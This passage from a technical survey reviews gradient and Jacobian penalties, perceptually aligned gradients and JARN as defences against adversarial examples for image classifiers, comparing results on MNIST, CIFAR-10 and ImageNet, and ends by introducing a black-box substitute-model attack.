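The main test was whether adversarial images transfer between networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez made FGSM images from each of the four networks and measured the accuracy of all four on every set. The network with the gradient penalty kept the highest accuracy on images made from the other networks when perturbations were large. The adversarially trained network was sometimes slightly better for ε up to 0.3, the size used in its training. A second attack, which steps towards a chosen wrong class instead of away from the right one, gave similar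 results.

The penalised network was vulnerable to attacks that used its own gradients. Images made from it also fooled the other three networks equally well. An attacker who cannot see a model's weights could therefore train a penalised network and use it to make the attack images. On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training was the most robust to white-box attacks and to ordinary transferred ones, but it too failed on images made from a penalised network.

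These experiments support only the claim that the penalty protects against adversarial examples made from ordinary models. Even there, the comparison with adversarial training somewhat favours the penalty, because Ross and Doshi-Velez selected λ for transfer accuracy and used a single perturbation size for adversarial training. Their accuracy tests also used single-step attacks, which are much weaker than PGD or AutoAttack.

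### Adversarial examples that people also misread

For attacks with many steps, Ross and Doshi-Velez stopped using accuracy to measure robustness. Attacks on the penalised network that started from a 0 or a 1 often produced images that looked like the attacker's target digit. If a person would also read the altered image as that digit, it is unclear whether the network made a mistake.

They ran a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 altered images, one for each combination of ten digits and three networks, and named the most and second most plausible labels. The MNIST images came from the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach, which uses the Jacobian to pick a few pixels and changes only those. The SVHN images came from the targeted gradient attack, repeated over several steps. Every image had fooled its corresponding network.

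On MNIST, the participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made from the penalised network and 2.0% of those from the undefended one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Under a looser measure, a network's mistake was reasonable if the participant found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit. This was true of 41.8% of the penalised network's mistakes and 26.0% of the undefended network's on MNIST, and of 81.5% and 63.3% on SVHN.

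The differences in reasonable mistakes are suggestive, but the sample was small and the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study left out the adversarially trained network, and its penalised networks used a variant of the penalty that replaces the correct label with equal probabilities for all classes.

The interpretability finding is weaker still, because it rests on visual inspection. Researchers often display an input gradient as an image to show which pixels a prediction depends on, but for ordinary networks this image looks like noise. The gradients of the penalised networks looked smoother and followed the shapes of the digits more closely. Ross and Doshi-Velez say they cannot make a quantitative claim about this, but they suggest that interpretability and robustness go together. Their reasoning is that if the gradient highlights meaningful strokes, an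 attack that follows it has to change the image in a way people can see.

### Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty on larger networks and against a wider set of attacks. They approximated the penalty with finite differences, which avoid double backpropagation. They ran four attacks on each of 1,000 test images and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The attacks were PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient-free attack that moves along the decision boundary, and an attack that approaches the boundary from the misclassified side. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but another attack did for a significant share.

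An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared the squared L1 penalty with seven-step adversarial training. The attacks are L-infinity, and the figures are percentages of images misclassified.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
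| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |

At 2/255, the stronger penalty cuts the error from 70.82% to 18.47%. At 8/255 it leaves an error of 58.69%, which is 12.7 percentage points higher than the 46.02% left by adversarial training on attacks of that size. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%, which understates the difference for large attacks. The gap is near 5 points only against the network trained on attacks of 2/255.

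That network has a lower error than the λ = 1 network in all three columns, although with only 1,000 images, the difference of 1.7 points at 2/255 could be due to chance. The penalty's advantage in this experiment was that training took less than half as long.

The penalty did better against L2 attacks. With a squared L2 penalty and λ = 1, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example the attacks found was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 for the undefended network. But the adversarially trained networks had been trained against only L-infinity attacks, and the penalised network misclassified 20.31% of clean images. With λ = 0.1, the penalised network had a clean error of 8.03% and a distance of 0.63, both slightly worse than for adversarial training at 2/255, which had a distance of 0.66.

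The method still fell far short of robustness at the scale of ImageNet. Finlay and Oberman trained ResNet-50 networks with the squared L2 penalty and reported top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the five most probable. The stronger penalty reduced this error from 90.21% to 52.79% at a perturbation size of 2/255, but only from 98.94% to 95.93% at 8/255. The other comparisons use top-1 error, which is never lower than top-5 error.

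The mismatch between an L2 penalty and an L-infinity attack may be part of the explanation. The penalty raised the average L2 distance to an adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75, but a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 12. Finlay and Oberman did not have the resources for multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so the experiment does not show how it compares with the penalty.

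### A Swin Transformer without adversarial examples

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the penalty with a newer architecture and obtained much better results. They trained a Swin-B on ImageNet to minimise

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇L‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The constant σ is there because the network receives pixel values divided by about 0.225, so a change of 4/255 in the image is a change of about 0.07 in the network's input. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives a cross-entropy with weight 1 and a penalty with weight 1.5 ε/σ. To first order, this is the loss under an attack of 6/255, half as large again as the attack in the test.

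Training started from a public network that already classified ImageNet well, which cut a run from 300 passes through the data to 100. The adversarially trained network for comparison started from the same kind of checkpoint and was trained with three PGD steps at 4/255. Both runs used ordinary data augmentation, such as recolouring images or blending pairs of them, but the penalised network was trained without adversarial examples.

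The gradient norm changes drastically in the first updates of training, and performance collapsed when the initial learning rate was high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore raised the penalty's weight gradually over the first five passes. They think the choice of optimiser may have contributed to the inconclusive results of earlier work, but their main explanation is that Swin uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

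| Swin-B training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training (PGD, three steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was 4.5 points at 4/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. This pattern is expected of a first-order method, since the linear approximation is best for small perturbations. However, all three tests used a network adversarially trained on attacks of 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that training it on smaller attacks might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255. For larger perturbations they used PGD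 with 100 steps instead of AutoAttack, and the gap grew but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

This experiment is good evidence that small gradients cause robustness rather than only accompany it. The penalty acts only on the gradient at clean images, and it raised robust accuracy from zero to more than half. But it also made the loss much less curved around those images, although the objective contains no term for curvature, so the smaller gradient norm may not account for all of the improvement. The norm also doesn't explain why the penalised network is still less robust than the adversarially trained one, since the average L2 norm of the loss gradient on clean images was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the standard network.

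### Changing the weight and the target of the penalty

A stronger penalty improves robustness somewhat but lowers clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the penalty's weight while keeping the sum of the penalty and cross-entropy weights at 2. To save time, they trained the original penalised network for another 30 epochs at each setting instead of training from scratch. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest value they found, but reduced clean accuracy from 77.78% to about 76.2%.

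At that setting, the penalised network trails the adversarially trained one by 3.6 points under attack and by about one point on clean images. The ratio of the two weights has risen from 1.5 to 2.3, so the objective corresponds to a first-order attack of more than 9/255. Training for robustness to larger attacks thus did not make up for the errors of the linear approximation.

The adversarially trained network almost always has a large loss gradient on the clean images it misclassifies, whereas the penalised network has a small gradient on many of the clean images it misclassifies. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to every training image, including misclassified ones, where a small gradient does not improve robust accuracy.

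Attempts to copy other features of the adversarially trained network's gradients were less successful. That network has many more gradient entries close to zero, nearly all of them in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on the green channel to imitate this, but robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38% and clean accuracy from 77.74% to 77.38%.

They also computed the penalty on altered images instead of clean ones. With Gaussian noise added to the images, ten more passes of training raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. With adversarial examples, one more pass starting from the adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. The penalty therefore adds very little after adversarial training.

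A smaller test on CIFAR-10 gave a similar trade-off. At 8/255, a penalised 18-layer residual network had a robust accuracy of 39.60% under AutoAttack, and an adversarially trained one had 42.05%. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

A defence that minimises gradients needs especially careful checks for gradient masking. AutoAttack partly guards against it, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran further checks on their Swin-B. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 200 in all but the black-box attack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. A larger version of AutoAttack, with another loss and another boundary search, added 0.08 points.

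They also made adversarial examples with PGD on the adversarially trained network and tested them on the penalised one. If the penalised network had misleading gradients, examples from a network with reliable gradients might well work better than a direct attack. They worked worse, with the penalised network's accuracy at 63.59% on the transferred examples and 54% under direct PGD. Ross and Doshi-Velez found the reverse for defensive distillation, where attacks on the distilled network's own vanishing gradients often failed and attacks transferred from other networks succeeded.

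Two more results support this. PGD that followed the raw gradient direction instead of its signs left accuracy at 65%, so the usual signed steps were the stronger attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation size grew, as it should for any classifier once the attacker can replace the image entirely. If accuracy had levelled off, the attack would have been failing for some reason other than robustness.

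Together, the checks make severe masking unlikely, but they don't rule out a better attack designed for this network. One of the leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, adds a special layer to an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the layer lowered the figure to 73.10%. A correction of that size would not overturn the main Swin result, though the gap to adversarial training would grow if only the penalised network lost accuracy.

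### Benchmarks and later work

The 56.12% in the Swin comparison is a fair baseline for one architecture and one training recipe, but it was not the best robust accuracy on ImageNet even in 2024. The adversarially trained Swin-L from the previous section reached 59.56% at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train a Swin-L with the penalty, so it is unknown whether their method would gain as much from a larger network as adversarial training does.

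Adversarial training has benefited considerably from scale. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, attributes progress on ImageNet to larger networks and record results on CIFAR-10 to 50 million additional training images. The top entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, from a 2024 paper, is a very wide residual network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%. The penalised CIFAR-10 network with 39.60% robust accuracy is much smaller and had far less training data, so the 34-point difference is weak evidence about which training method is better. But nobody appears to have shown that a gradient penalty can match the top entry's robust accuracy with the same resources.

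No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Swin result either, and recent work bears on it only indirectly. *DREG* (2026) compares a penalty on the Jacobians of individual layers with a baseline that penalises the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient, and reports that the baseline "consistently underperforms". Its explanation is that a network can have a small gradient from input to output while individual layers amplify changes that other layers then suppress. This is weak evidence about adversarial robustness, since the layer-wise method is meant as a general-purpose regulariser. The squared L2 norm is also not the penalty that worked on Swin.

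*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026, preprint) removes the input gradient altogether. The method computes adversarial examples from a linear approximation built from the network's weights, so training needs only extra forward passes and the usual update. The models match adversarial training with three PGD steps up to a relative L2 perturbation size of 0.02, and with 40 steps up to 0.012. They fall behind at larger sizes, which Tiana C. attributes to the approximation being local. Similarly, the penalised Swin-B nearly matched adversarial training at 1/255 but fell further behind as the attacks grew.

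## Penalising and shaping the Jacobian of the logits

A penalty on the loss gradient has almost no effect on images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, which includes most training images once the network fits them well. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits does not weaken as confidence grows. It limits how fast every logit changes with the input, for the wrong classes as well as the correct one.

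### The Frobenius penalty

The usual measure of the Jacobian's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, minimised

L + (λ/2)‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F² = Σ_i ‖∇z_i‖₂²

averaged over each batch of images. For a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so this is ordinary weight decay. In a deep network the two differ. On handwritten digits (MNIST), weight decay reduced the average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 4.6, and the Jacobian penalty reduced it to 1.1.

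Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connect the norm to the distance an L2 attacker has to cover. To first order, that distance is at least

(smallest logit margin) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

The proof starts from the estimate that divides each margin by the norm of the difference between two logit gradients. The square of that norm is at most twice the sum of the two gradients' squared norms, and that sum is at most ‖J‖_F².

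For the two-input classifier with margin 0.35 and margin gradient (3, −4), this bound is tight when the two logits have gradients (1.5, −2) and (−1.5, 2). Then ‖J‖_F is √12.5 ≈ 3.54 and the bound is 0.35/5 = 0.07, which is the true distance. If the first logit instead has gradient (3, −4) and the second is constant, the margin and the true distance stay the same, but ‖J‖_F rises to 5 and the bound drops to 0.049. The difference comes from the average of the two gradients, (1.5, −2), which moves both logits together and doesn't affect the prediction. Training can remove this shared part without reducing accuracy. Any further reduction in the penalty has to come from shrinking the differences between the gradients, which can improve robustness.

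Hein and Andriushchenko proposed the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which sums ‖∇z_i − ∇z_j‖₂² over all pairs of classes. Expanding the squares shows that it equals 2K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting the average row from every row. A network can subtract the average logit in its last layer without changing any probability, so this penalty and the squared Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian have the same best solutions if their weights match. When one does better in an experiment, the likely reasons are the penalty's strength, its exact form or the optimiser.

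### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the square root of the sum of the squared Jacobian entries over all images, whereas Hoffman and colleagues omitted the square root. Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained each network without the penalty, then continued training with it. On MNIST, using the penalty from the start gave slightly lower clean accuracy (98.35% against 98.44%) and slightly less robustness.

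Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes. They reported the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, averaged over images. DeepFool works with logit differences, so rescaling a network's logits does not improve its score.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | DeepFool distance, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool distance, CIFAR-100 | DeepFool distance, MNIST |
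|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.79% | 1.21% | 0.61% | 20.67% |
| Adversarial training | 88.88% | 1.23% | 1.23% | 22.38% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 88.56% | 1.43% | 0.76% | 23.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 88.91% | 2.08% | not run | 29.03% |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 3.42% | 1.55% | 34.24% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 88.49% | 6.03% | 3.34% | 36.29% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone nearly tripled the distance, and combining it with adversarial training increased the distance fivefold, with little change in clean accuracy. For an image with an L2 norm of 30, the average perturbation would grow from 0.36 to 1.03 with the penalty alone and to 1.81 with the combination.

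The adversarial training in the table, which the penalty also appears to beat, was very weak. It raised the CIFAR-10 distance by 0.02 percentage points, whereas the PGD-based training in Finlay and Oberman's experiments increased the average L2 distance more than fivefold. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed altered images into each batch and found that the result depended on the proportion they used. On MNIST, using DeepFool images for half of each batch reduced the distance to 18.74%, which is worse than with no defence.

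On MNIST, the penalty cut the average Frobenius norm by a factor of 4.4 on clean images and 3.4 on attacked ones, but increased the distance only by a factor of 1.7. The distance would have grown more if the margins had stayed the same, so they probably shrank too. The effect of λ fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the distance from 3.42% to 4.83% and lowered clean accuracy to 86.30%. At λ = 5, the distance fell back to 4.60% and accuracy dropped to 81.46%.

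The penalised networks also did better against FGSM than those with the other defences. The exception was the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack on MNIST, where the loss-gradient penalty did better. That attack makes large changes to a few pixels. Changing n pixels by A each gives a perturbation with L2 norm √n·|A|, so a defence that increases the L2 distance can still leave an image open to an attacker who minimises n regardless of A.

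### Larger networks and iterative attacks

Hoffman and colleagues used the squared penalty throughout training and estimated it with random projections, which kept the computation manageable for datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm of a convolutional network's Jacobian from 115.1 to 4.0, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy to 80.7% but also raised the norm to 184.2, so a network can perform well on clean test images and still have a very large Jacobian.

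Hoffman and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD in steps of 1/255 and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the class. On MNIST, the penalty by itself gave higher accuracy than adversarial training under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the results with the Carlini-Wagner attack were similar, but those with PGD were mixed at large perturbations when the network also had adversarial training. They estimate that the penalty can typically double the distance to an adversarial example without much loss of clean accuracy. In a preliminary test on ImageNet with an 18-layer residual network, the penalty again helped against both attacks but made no visible difference against random noise.

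The adversarial training in these comparisons was also weak. It used single FGSM steps with ε drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, while the PGD attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. That is about twelve times the largest change used in training, so there is little reason to expect the training to protect against it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack could not fool the CIFAR-10 residual network on some images even at large distances, which suggests that the attack itself sometimes failed. Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned its settings carefully.

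The evidence from both papers is thin by present standards. FGSM takes only one step, and DeepFool follows a single path to a decision boundary and may miss a closer one, so the distances it reports can be too large. Neither paper ran a mix of white-box and black-box attacks comparable to AutoAttack, which did not exist until 2020. The two papers make it likely that the Frobenius penalty moves decision boundaries away from the data, but they do not give a robust accuracy comparable to the penalised Swin-B's 51.58%.

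### Other norms of the Jacobian

The Frobenius norm combines all the entries of the Jacobian, but an attacker gains only from the input direction that changes the logits most. An operator norm measures this largest change, defined as the size of the largest output the matrix can produce from an input of size one. It is the spectral norm if input and output are both measured in the L2 norm, and the infinity norm if both are measured in the L-infinity norm.

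Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, propose penalising the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian instead. They use the transpose of J, with one row for each input value and one column for each logit, so a CIFAR-100 image gives a matrix with 3,072 rows and 100 columns. The two-to-infinity norm is the largest L2 norm of any row, so it measures how strongly the single most influential input value affects the logits as a group. Frobenius and spectral norms tend to grow with the number of rows, whereas a maximum over rows need not, and Tsyganov and colleagues expected this closer control of each row to make a better penalty.

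They trained a WideResNet-16-10, a residual network with 16 wide layers, on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The penalty was λ times the square of the chosen norm. They attacked the models with FGSM and two-step PGD, both at 2/255, and averaged the results over three runs.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD was 11.7% without a penalty, 11.3% with the spectral penalty and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity penalty. On TinyImageNet, it was 20.2% without a penalty, 19.7% with the infinity penalty, 20.0% with the spectral penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty and 23.4% with the two-to-infinity penalty. Under FGSM, the Frobenius penalty lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 23.5% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 30.4% to 31.1% on TinyImageNet.

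The gains of about three points are several times the reported spread between runs, so they are probably real for these attacks. Their practical value is doubtful, because two steps of PGD at a quarter of the usual CIFAR perturbation size still made the best CIFAR-100 network misclassify more than 85% of the images, and the comparison includes no adversarially trained network. The Frobenius penalty had almost no effect, which is odd given the earlier results. It may have been too weak to matter, since it left clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 practically unchanged, at 75.7% against 75.5%.

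The theory does not explain why penalising the two-to-infinity norm should help against the L-infinity attacks in the experiment. Applied to the transposed Jacobian, this norm gives the largest L2 change in the logits that an *L1* attack of size one can cause, and such an attack does best by changing only one input value. Suppose that in one Jacobian, a single input value has a row of norm 10 and the others have no effect, while in another, 100 input values have rows of norm 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of 10, but their two-to-infinity norms are 10 and 1, so the penalty is much lower for the second. Yet the second may be ten times as vulnerable to an L-infinity attack, since an attack of size 0.01 can move its logits by up to 1, compared with 0.1 for the first.

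### Penalising some layers or directions

A deep network's Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian as a defence against adversarial examples, but they judged this too computationally demanding and penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the layer-wise penalty is a stronger constraint. Suppose one layer multiplies a feature by 10 and the next layer ignores it. The feature doesn't affect the full Jacobian, but the layer-wise penalty still discourages the first layer from computing it. According to Hoffman and colleagues, later researchers reported that layer-wise penalties reduced clean accuracy and improved robustness only marginally.

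*DREG*, the layer-wise penalty from the previous section, takes the opposite view and targets such hidden amplification, but it offers more argument than experimental evidence that this improves adversarial robustness.

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured what happens when the penalty covers only part of a network. They penalised the Jacobian from the input to the second-to-last layer, and in another run to the third-to-last. On MNIST, the DeepFool distance was 34.24% with the full Jacobian, 28.16% with the penalty ending one layer earlier and 23.19% with it ending two layers earlier, compared with 20.67% for no defence. They explain that the remaining, unpenalised layers can amplify the signal again. When they fixed the last layer's weights to prevent this, the distance for the second-to-last layer rose only to 29.61%. Under the saliency-map attack, stopping at the second-to-last layer worked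 better than penalising the full Jacobian, so the ranking depends on the attack.

One can also limit the penalty to certain directions. The loss-gradient penalty already does this on the output side, since it depends on the Jacobian only along p − y. On the input side, one could penalise ‖Ju‖₂² for a chosen unit vector u, such as the direction of an attack. The network can then still respond to harmless changes in the input, whereas a penalty on the full norm would suppress that response.

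If a penalty covers only one attack direction, an attacker can switch to another. In the two-input example, the best L-infinity attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂, reaching the boundary at ε = 0.05. Suppose a penalty along that direction changes the margin's gradient from (3, −4) to (3, 3). The old attack no longer changes the margin, but lowering both inputs reduces it by 6ε, so the boundary is at 0.35/6 ≈ 0.058, hardly farther than before. Training with a directional penalty would have to recompute the attack every few updates, as adversarial training does.

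### Gradients that look like images

The penalties so far all reduce the size of some quantity, but another approach is based on what the gradients of robust networks look like. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that the loss gradient of an adversarially trained network, displayed as a picture, loosely resembles the input image, whereas an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. Researchers call gradients that resemble the input perceptually aligned.

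Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that the pattern extends beyond adversarial training to networks with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. They changed an image's pixels step by step to raise the score of some class. With an ordinary network, this usually produces a grainy version of the original image. With a smoothed or adversarially trained network, the result resembles a member of the class.

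*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) finds that the gradients of robust classifiers are perceptually similar to the score of a diffusion model, which is the direction of change that makes an image more probable as a natural picture. It attributes this alignment to robustness against changes that lead away from natural images. It also distinguishes weak, "bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently, so more robustness does not necessarily make gradients look better.

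These observations start from robust models and describe how their gradients look. Arguing the reverse, that gradients with this look make a model robust, requires a reason why the gradient's direction should matter. Walker and colleagues' geometry of normal-aligned classifiers provides one for linear classifiers without an offset, where the L2 distance from an image to the boundary is greatest when the weights point along the image, whatever their size. Direction therefore has an advantage over size as a training target, because a network cannot meet a target for direction by shrinking its logits.

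For other networks, the link is looser. Christian Etmann and colleagues proved in 2019 that the linearised distance is at most

|x·g| / ‖g‖₂ + C / ‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the difference between the top two logits and C is a positive constant. Poor alignment therefore tends to limit robustness. But this is an upper bound, so raising it does not guarantee that the distance will grow.

### Training the gradient to pass for an image

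Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look like images. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a discriminator network cannot tell from real ones. They use "Jacobian" to mean the gradient of the loss, not the matrix of logit gradients.

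At each step, JARN adds uniform noise to the training images, computes the cross-entropy and backpropagates it to the pixels. A small adaptor network then converts the loss gradient into the range of pixel values. The discriminator receives both real images and converted gradients and learns to separate them, while the classifier and the adaptor learn to make the separation fail. The classifier minimises

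L + λ · L_adv

where L_adv is low when the discriminator takes gradients for images. Chan and colleagues found that using JARN for only the last quarter of training gave similar robustness, and they report results for that version.

The JARN paper proves that L_adv reaches its minimum when each converted gradient is identical to its own input image, which would make the alignment term in Etmann's bound as large as possible. But the discriminator isn't given the image that a gradient came from, so L_adv is just as low if every converted gradient looks like some other training image, provided that together they have the same distribution as the training images. The adaptor further weakens the link between L_adv and alignment because it can rescale and recolour the gradient. JARN therefore encourages gradients to look like images in general, whereas Etmann's bound concerns each gradient's alignment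 with its own input.

The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform noise only | 94.0% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 95.7% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 91.7% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
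| JARN and FGSM adversarial training | 84.8% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| PGD adversarial training, seven steps | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

JARN clearly beats standard training, but it includes training with noise, which alone accounts for much of the gain. Compared with noise alone, the discriminator adds 5.4 points of accuracy under five steps of PGD and 8 points under twenty. It added more on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where accuracy under twenty steps was 2.0% for the standard network, 9.2% with noise and 26.8% with JARN.

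Doubling the attack from ten steps to twenty also cut JARN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost in half, to 15.5%, so a stronger attack would probably reduce it well below that. Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking one JARN network with examples made from another. Accuracy was 17.4%, slightly higher than under the direct attack, which is some evidence against masking but does not show that twenty steps were enough.

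FGSM adversarial training alone collapses under PGD, and adding JARN prevented this. But between ten and twenty PGD steps, the combined network lost 5.1 points of accuracy, while the PGD-trained one lost 1.4. The combined network's lead shrank to 0.8 points, and a longer attack might well reverse the order.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the third row that shaping the gradient protects better than shrinking it. That comparison is unfair to the penalty, because their penalised network was more accurate on clean images than the standard one, which suggests a very small λ. Finlay and Oberman's stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, but their network still classified about 41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 under the best of four attacks. This is far above JARN's 15.5%, though the networks and test sets differ.

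On MNIST at ε = 0.3, JARN had 98.1% accuracy under both five and forty steps of PGD, compared with 98.8% on clean images, while the standard network's accuracy fell to zero under attack. JARN's accuracy drops so little under PGD that it should be tested with a different kind of attack before anyone takes the result as robustness.

### Class images and edges as targets

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained the gradients to align with explicit targets, images that represent the classes, and used no discriminator. Unlike JARN's objective, this ties each gradient to something meaningful for its class. They report "significant robustness" in networks trained this way across several datasets and architectures. They also found that robustness increased with the degree of alignment, and that adding their objective to existing forms of adversarial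 training improved robustness further.

Robustness rises with the degree of alignment, which is valuable evidence that alignment itself contributes to robustness. If the gains came from a side effect of the extra training, such as a longer schedule, there would be no obvious reason for this relation. However, a side effect that grows with alignment could still explain it, and gradient size is an obvious candidate.

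In the study that produced the penalised Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a much simpler target, training a network to concentrate its loss gradient on the edges in each image, with no term for the gradient's norm. Edges are only a crude part of what makes a gradient look like a picture, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.02%, compared with 0% for a standard Swin-B and 51.58% for the norm penalty. This is stronger evidence than JARN's results because AutoAttack is a harder test than twenty steps of PGD.

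### Whether image-like gradients cause robustness

The three interventions indicate that image-like gradients can contribute to robustness as well as result from it. In each, training changed how the gradients looked without relying on adversarial examples, and the networks became harder to attack. If image-like gradients were only a by-product of robustness, forcing a network to have them should not have made it more robust.

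It is less clear that the resemblance itself improves robustness. The gradient norm can change during training even if the objective leaves it out, since a network can make its gradient more image-like by removing the noisy part, which also makes the gradient smaller. Concentrating the gradient on edges would help against L-infinity attacks even at a constant L2 norm. If edges take up a tenth of the input values and the gradient is spread evenly over them, its L1 norm is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times that of a gradient with the same L2 norm spread evenly over the whole image. To first order, the attack then loses about two thirds of its effect because the gradient is sparse, not because it looks like an image. A direct test would compare networks with the same gradient norm and margins but different gradient directions.

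An image-like gradient is also not sufficient for robustness. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 2 at some image and a gradient that looks exactly like that image. We can subtract a ripple, 1 − cos(300t), from the margin, where t is the distance moved in some noise-like direction at right angles to the gradient. The ripple has zero slope at the image, so the gradient there is unchanged. But at t = π/300 ≈ 0.01, the ripple reduces the margin to zero. Training the gradient at the data points, whether for size or direction, constrains such ripples only indirectly.

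In the Swin experiments, the objective that targets the norm gave 16.6 points more robust accuracy than the one that targets edges. Part of that gap may arise because an edge map is a crude target, since Ganz and colleagues found that better alignment brought more robustness. Still, the evidence suggests that a gradient's appearance is one contributor to robustness, partly through its effect on the norm, but a poor substitute for measuring robustness under attack.

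## Jacobian-based dataset augmentation for imitating a classifier

Besides penalising the input gradient, one can use it to choose new training inputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) described an early method of this kind, designed for attackers. They wanted to make adversarial examples for a classifier that they could reach only over the internet and that returned only a class label for each input. They did not know its weights and assumed that an attacker would have no large training set.

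An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can't compute its gradient from them, and comparing the labels of nearby images reveals little about the gradient because a slight change to an image rarely changes its label. Papernot and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier, the substitute, to imitate the target classifier. They could run FGSM on the substitute because they knew its weights, and they relied on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the target.

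The difficulty is choosing which inputs the target should label, since there are far too many possible images to query them all. Papernot and colleagues tried using Gaussian noise to choose inputs, but the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the target's usual inputs.

### The data-generation loop

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation starts from a few realistic inputs and lets the substitute propose the rest.

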